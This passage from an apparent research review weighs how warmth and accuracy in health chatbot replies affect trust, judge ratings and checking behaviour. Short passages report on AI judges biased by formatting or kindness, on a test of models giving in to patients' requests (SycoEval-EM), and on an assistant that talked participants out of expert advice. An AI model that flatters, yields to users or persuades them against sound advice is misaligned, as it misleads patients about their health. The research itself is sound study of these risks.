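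Researchers can assess whole consultations with an established questionnaire such as the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, in which patients score a clinician from 1 to 5 on ten points. *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* lists the points, which include explaining things and involving the patient in decisions as well as listening and compassion. A clearer explanation could therefore raise the score without added warmth.

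There is good evidence that CARE measures something close to empathy. It correlates at 0.84 and 0.77 with two other empathy questionnaires, according to *Measuring compassionate healthcare with the 12-item Schwartz Center Compassionate Care Scale*. But it is poor at separating good clinicians from excellent ones. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* reports that about a quarter of patients gave the maximum score when researchers developed the measure.

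Patients' CARE scores may also change over time. In *Validity and reliability of a Korean version*, answers to the ten items were highly consistent with one another (0.97 out of a maximum of 1), but patients' first and second scores correlated at only 0.53. If the differences between the two scores were all random error, they would shrink a standardised effect by about 27% and nearly double the required sample size.

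The Jefferson patient scale is shorter, with five items. *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* gives its reliability as 0.88, compared with 0.97 for CARE. Both questionnaires ask about a clinician, and some of CARE's items, such as the one about letting patients tell their story, make little sense for a single written reply. For single replies, one or two plain questions may be enough. Experts in Kumar and colleagues' study rated whether a message would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted and so on, and eight of the nine ratings overlapped heavily.

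Clinicians' ratings are the best available measure of accuracy, provided the clinicians grade a plain list of each reply's medical claims, as in the before-and-after check. They should rate danger separately, because a reply with fewer false claims can still be more dangerous.

AI judges do well when the behaviour is easy to see. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three AI judges decided whether models had given in to patients' requests in 95 simulated emergency conversations. The panel agreed with each physician almost perfectly (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94), but it never used the label "avoidance", which the physicians gave to 5% and 11% of the conversations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion,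 so a judge that detects missing facts well still needs a separate test on empathy.

An answer's appearance can sway AI judges more than it sways people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings or bullet points. Four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. If warm replies contain emojis or extra formatting, AI judges might score them higher for that reason.

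An AI judge may also rate a reply more highly because it is kind, which *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) calls sentiment bias. The four ibuprofen replies can be used to test for this. If the judge gives the warm, wrong reply a higher mark for accuracy than the neutral, wrong one, it should not mark accuracy in this experiment. An AI judge can also miss a lack of warmth. In *EmplifAI*, human raters faulted the GPT model's replies for lacking emotional validation, a flaw the AI judge had overlooked.

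Behaviour, such as whether people check a reply, is the measure closest to what matters for safety, but it also reflects their habits. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log which websites participants visited, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 never did. Checking therefore depends much more on the person than on the reply, so an experiment may need many participants to detect any effect of warmth on checking.

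Whether people seek care is even harder to study. Researchers cannot ethically let people act on wrong medical advice, so when an experiment includes wrong answers, they can only ask participants what they would do. They can make that decision more realistic by paying a small bonus for good choices or by recruiting people who have had the condition. To learn what patients actually do, they could follow up with consenting users of a real chatbot and ask whether they took the medicine or called a clinician. As long as the advice was safe, researchers could randomly assign these users a warm or neutral style to test whether warmth helps people follow good advice. They would still have to rely on hypothetical decisions to test whether warmth makes people more likely to follow bad advice.

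## What experiments on warmth and accuracy have found

Only one of the experiments closest to the two-by-two design varied warmth and correctness independently, and it used general-knowledge questions. Studies of health chatbots have usually varied one of the two, or something related, such as how confident or conversational a reply sounds. Their results seem to conflict because the studies changed different things.

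### When the health advice is wrong

Denecke and Gabarron found the largest effect of accuracy. Their 115 participants trusted inaccurate advice 2.0 points less than accurate advice on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.1). Willingness to follow the advice differed by nearly the same amount, averaging 5.1 for the accurate exchanges and 3.1 for the inaccurate ones.

"Tone" in this study means confident or tentative wording, so the study did not test warmth. The table shows the average of the published ratings for each kind of exchange.

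| Statement, rated 1 to 7 | Accurate, confident | Accurate, tentative | Inaccurate, confident | Inaccurate, tentative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sounds confident | 5.39 | 5.33 | 4.01 | 4.10 |
| I would follow the advice | 5.10 | 5.16 | 2.62 | 3.73 |

The tentative wording hardly changed how confident the chatbot seemed, while accurate advice raised its confidence rating by more than a point. Perhaps advice seems more confident to people who already agree with it. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone has little influence on trust, but their study is weak evidence for this because participants barely noticed the difference in tone.

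People seem more willing to follow tentative errors than confident ones, but the two kinds of error were also about different topics. One confident error was advice to ignore recurring heartburn, while a tentative one was blaming a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration. Everyone also read the exchanges in the same order, so they may have become better at spotting errors as they went along.

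Accuracy also mattered a great deal to people with some training. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with ASHAs, India's community health workers. In scenarios with little ambiguity, the odds of trusting correct advice were 3.9 times the odds of trusting incorrect advice. At that ratio, a worker who trusted half of the incorrect advice would trust about 80% of the correct advice. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide (1.7 to 9.1), so the share of correct advice trusted could be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

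People without medical training may judge advice by whether it fits their expectations. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested this on 1,502 US adults in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. Each participant read conversations about diet, chest discomfort and egg freezing, with advice supposedly from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In the diet and chest discomfort conversations, the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was intuitive or counterintuitive, and they intended the counterintuitive advice to be accurate too. For chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

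Participants rated the credibility of intuitive advice at 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that of counterintuitive advice at 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for advice about chest discomfort and 0.20 for advice about diet. The supposed source of the advice had an effect of similar size. Advice scored 3.53 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 when attributed to the AI nurse and 3.21 when attributed to ChatGPT. When participants said whether the person should take the advice, its intuitiveness affected their answers about twice as much as its source did.

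The experiment varied neither warmth nor accuracy, so it cannot show which raises trust more. But it suggests another explanation for Denecke and Gabarron's result. Their participants may have rejected some errors because the advice sounded odd, and people who judge advice that way will also reject correct advice that surprises them. The pregnant woman who believes ibuprofen is safe at the normal dose might find the correct reply less credible than the wrong one.

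### Friendlier wording in health chatbots

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, came closest to testing whether a friendlier style makes people believe false medical claims. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The replies were more conversational for some people than for others. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University article, that people who got the highly conversational version found the information more credible.

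The article gives no effect sizes, so the conversational style may have convinced people or only moved them from firm disbelief to mild doubt. Everyone received false information, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy matters, or whether the style would have raised trust in true claims as much. A conversational reply may also differ from a plain one in more than warmth. Sundar suggests that such replies seem tailored to the person's question, and people might reasonably take that as a sign of competence.

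Sympathetic phrases did not help a Belgian chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021, Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues tested it on 196 adults who had not yet had a vaccine and so had a real decision to make (*The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, 2023). Participants asked their own questions for three to five minutes. For a random half, the chatbot added phrases such as "Good question!" and "I understand your concern", or reminded them that the choice was theirs. The researchers also varied whether a vaccine expert or a group of ordinary people endorsed the chatbot, but this had no detectable effect.

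Participants rated how much the chatbot respected their autonomy and understood them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94 with the added sympathetic phrases and 3.05 without them (p = 0.34). Willingness to use or recommend the chatbot was 3.15 with the phrases and 3.45 without them (p = 0.08). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the chatbot scored lower with the phrases on both measures.

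The phrases did the most harm when the chatbot repeatedly said that it did not understand. Among people who got this reply to about 13% of their questions, the sympathetic phrases lowered the autonomy rating by about 0.4 points. The researchers found no such pattern for how often the chatbot answered wrongly, perhaps because people are less likely to notice a wrong answer than a reply that admits failure.

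This finding is fragile. Only 44 people received the "I don't understand" reply, and how often they got it depended on what they asked, so the researchers could not assign it at random. The finding was also the only significant result among four measures of conversation quality. The chatbot chose from a fixed set of 181 answers, and current models rarely fail this way. They can still express sympathy and then miss the point of a question, which might annoy people for the same reason.

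Huang and colleagues studied satisfaction rather than trust. GPT-4o answered 40 questions about children's infections in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each of the 191 caregivers compared two styles for each of three questions, which produced 1,146 sets of ratings. The researchers estimated how well the ratings of eight qualities predicted overall satisfaction.

| Quality, as the caregiver rated it | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
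|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95 to 3.27 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 | 1.69 to 2.73 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38 to 2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43 to 2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19 to 1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27 to 1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14 to 1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 | 0.82 to 1.33 |

An odds ratio of 1.48 means that each extra point for empathy, on a 5-point scale, multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 1.48. Two extra points multiplied them by 1.48², or 2.19, about as much as one extra point for thoroughness. Accuracy had a higher odds ratio than empathy, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

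Each odds ratio also holds the other seven ratings constant. If warmth makes an answer seem more credible and therefore more satisfying, that part of its effect counts towards credibility, so 1.48 may understate warmth's full effect. But a caregiver who liked an answer for any reason may have rated everything about it generously, which would inflate the odds ratios.

The parents' comments help explain why they disagreed so much about empathy. They praised a warm or natural tone in 118 of 443 positive comments. Of the 415 negative comments, 77 were complaints that an answer was cold and 37 that it was too empathetic. Some parents found sympathy reassuring when they were alarmed. Others wanted it only when nothing was urgent, and one objected to an AI "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table" in an emergency. A few said that sympathy from a machine made them doubt the information.

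### Experiments outside medicine

*The Decision to Verify* is the one experiment that varied both warmth and correctness. People could look anything up before answering each multiple-choice question, and the experiment measured reliance directly by recording whether they chose the chatbot's answer.

The researchers report effects in log-odds, which become odds ratios when *e* is raised to that power. For example, e^0.72 is about 2.1.

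| Effect on agreeing with the chatbot | Log-odds | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm style, when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Warm style, when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Warm style, all answers | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Correct answer, all answers | 1.12 | 3.1 | below 0.001 |

Someone who accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would have accepted about two-thirds of the warm one's. The researchers emphasise this result because it was statistically significant, while the effect on correct answers narrowly was not. But the two effects are almost the same size, differing by 0.06 with a margin of error of roughly 0.9 in either direction. The results are consistent with warmth making people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and give no real evidence that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

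That would also explain why warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right (p = 0.225). The chatbot was right half the time, so agreeing with it more often helped people about as often as it hurt them.

Correctness probably affected agreement more than warmth did, but the gap could be small, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 2.2 to 4.3 for correctness and 0.9 to 2.7 for warmth. Participants could also search the web, and some presumably rejected wrong answers because of what they found. A patient who does not check a reply is less likely to notice that it is wrong.

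Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared warmth with competence in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Their 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, had 2,070 exchanges with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0, each about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, the prompt told the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, the prompt varied two kinds of empathy.

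Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.31 points on a 7-point scale, while raising warmth from minimal to maximal increased it by only 0.60. Participants' ratings suggest that the competence and warmth instructions were about equally strong, since they raised perceived competence by 2.97 points and perceived warmth by 2.83. Trust therefore rose by 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence and by 0.21 for each point of perceived warmth.

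Almost all of warmth's effect came from moving from minimal to medium warmth, which added 0.54 points. Moving from medium to maximal added about 0.06, which was not significant. Trust rose by about 0.5 points when the AI showed that it understood the person's perspective, but seeming to share the person's feelings had no detectable effect. This suggests that a medical chatbot would earn more trust by saying "it makes sense to be worried" than "I'm heartbroken for you", though the participants were not discussing an illness.

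The third experiment found that warmth could make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a city deciding whether to set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. The 407 participants, all from the United Kingdom, first read experts' advice to approve the budget and made a decision. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

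The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral. The warm version praised questions and used emojis. With some participants in each group, the assistant explained the arguments through their job, studies or hobbies. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Afterwards, they also made their decision again and rated their trust in the assistant on two scales, one for emotional trust and one for trust in its competence.

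Neither kind of trust differed significantly between the four versions. The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or references to the person's background alone made it about 7 points less persuasive, but adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. The researchers suggest that praise and emojis made the assistant seem less competent, which is possible, but they did not test it. The separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for length and readability, which both features had changed.

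The decisions reflected none of this. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Evidently, even a neutral chatbot can talk many people out of expert advice. But neither side was right, so the experiment cannot show whether warmth helps a bad argument more than a good one.

### Verification buttons and disclaimers

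If a friendly style makes people more willing to agree, a developer might add a prompt to check the AI's answers. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned people to see a small icon warning of possible errors, a check button they had to click before continuing, a check button they could ignore, or nothing. According to McVerry, the icon alone was not enough, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

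People who choose to click may already be suspicious. Someone who doubts that ginger beats chemotherapy is more likely to look for the evidence, and would have trusted the claim less even without the button. Requiring everyone in a group to click avoids this problem. Comparing that whole group with the group that had no button would show how checking affects trust, but McVerry's article does not report the comparison.

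Checking also has to lead people to the right answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, visiting more ordinary websites had no detectable relation to answering correctly (p = 0.66), perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree. People who consulted more AI sources did better, and Yazan and colleagues recommend checking with another AI tool. But people did no better than usual on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. Those who use several AI tools may be better at this kind of task, or they may have saved their extra checking for the hardest questions.

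In the same experiment, people who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to open outside sources, though they were more willing to question the chatbot itself. Any optional button would therefore mostly serve the people who need it least. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, so a warm chatbot could still mislead people without making them less careful.

The evidence for disclaimers is weaker. Seven of the 15 exchanges in Denecke and Gabarron's survey included one. After reading those seven, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. The low was for accurate advice about a rash, and the high was for the false claim that heartburn is never dangerous. Among exchanges without a disclaimer, the highest share was about 88%. The advice and the symptom seem to have mattered more than the disclaimer, though the disclaimers' wording varied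 too much for a proper test.

The caregivers in the study by Huang and colleagues liked disclaimers on answers about doses or serious symptoms. On routine questions, some found the same words patronising, and one said that constant warnings reduced confidence in all the advice. Denecke and Gabarron recommend tying the warning to the symptom and to a specific action. In the ibuprofen case, "Check with your midwife or pharmacist before taking any painkiller" would be more useful than "I am an AI and cannot diagnose". It would also give the woman a chance to find out if the chatbot had wrongly told her that ibuprofen was safe. Neither study tested whether such a warning changes what people do.

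### Why the results differ

The table compares what the studies varied and measured.

| Study | Was warmth varied? | Was accuracy varied? | Were the people patients? | Was behaviour measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denecke and Gabarron | No, only confident or tentative wording | Yes, but not independently of topic and tone | No, they imagined the situation | No, only intentions |
| Liao and Sundar | Conversational style | No, all the information was false | No, they tested an assistant | Clicks on the check buttons |
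| Huang and colleagues | Yes, as one of four styles | No, only perceived accuracy | Caregivers, with prepared questions | No |
| Trzebiński and colleagues | Sympathetic phrases | No, it depended on the questions | Unvaccinated adults with their own questions | No, only intentions |
| Landrum and colleagues | No | No | No, they read about someone else | No |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, answers chosen and websites visited |
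| Kadambi and colleagues | Yes | No, competence instead | No | No |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Yes | No, there was no right answer | No | A decision about an invented city |

The studies disagree about accuracy largely because some errors were more obvious than others. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, trust dropped by 2.0 points, a third of their scale. In the MIT study, inaccurate answers scored only 0.20 points lower on a 5-point scale, a twentieth of its range. People are likely to doubt advice to ignore recurring heartburn, whereas many of GPT-3's errors were fluent answers to unfamiliar questions. The wrong reply about ibuprofen is more like GPT-3's errors, because it names a common medicine, mentions the normal dose and contains nothing most people would find strange.

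The degree of warmth also matters, but mainly at the cold end of the scale. The neutral chatbots in *The Decision to Verify* and *Personalized to Persuade* both scored above the middle of the warmth scale. If trust levels off at medium warmth, as Kadambi and colleagues found, adding emojis to an already friendly chatbot should do little for trust, while making a curt one civil could do much more. A study that finds no difference in trust between friendly and very friendly chatbots therefore does not show that patients would trust a cold one just as much.

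Warmth increased agreement in one of these two experiments and made no difference to decisions in the other. The warm and neutral versions differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in perceived warmth in both, so the strength of the warmth cannot explain the different results. The tasks, however, were very different. In *The Decision to Verify*, people had to pick one answer to a factual question, often after finding sources that contradicted each other. A friendly tone may sway people who are unsure and have to choose. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people weighed arguments about a fictional city, and a wrong decision had no consequences for them. A frightened patient with conflicting search results is more like the people in *The Decision to Verify*, but nobody has tested that directly.

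Warmth changed how confident people were in the experts on the flood barrier, but not what they decided. A shift of 7 points out of 100 may be too small to reverse a yes-or-no decision. Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style made false health claims more credible, but their experiment did not ask anyone to act on them. It remains unknown how many patients would follow bad advice because of its style.

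*The Decision to Verify* is the only study that can show whether warmth or accuracy matters more. It found that accuracy did, for general-knowledge questions with search tools available. Kadambi and colleagues found that competence mattered much more than warmth, but their prompt controlled how capable the chatbot appeared, and nobody checked whether its statements were true. Huang and colleagues can compare perceived accuracy with perceived empathy as predictors of satisfaction, but they can't show how actual errors affect trust. None of the other five studies can show whether warmth or accuracy matters more, including the two that gave people false medical information.
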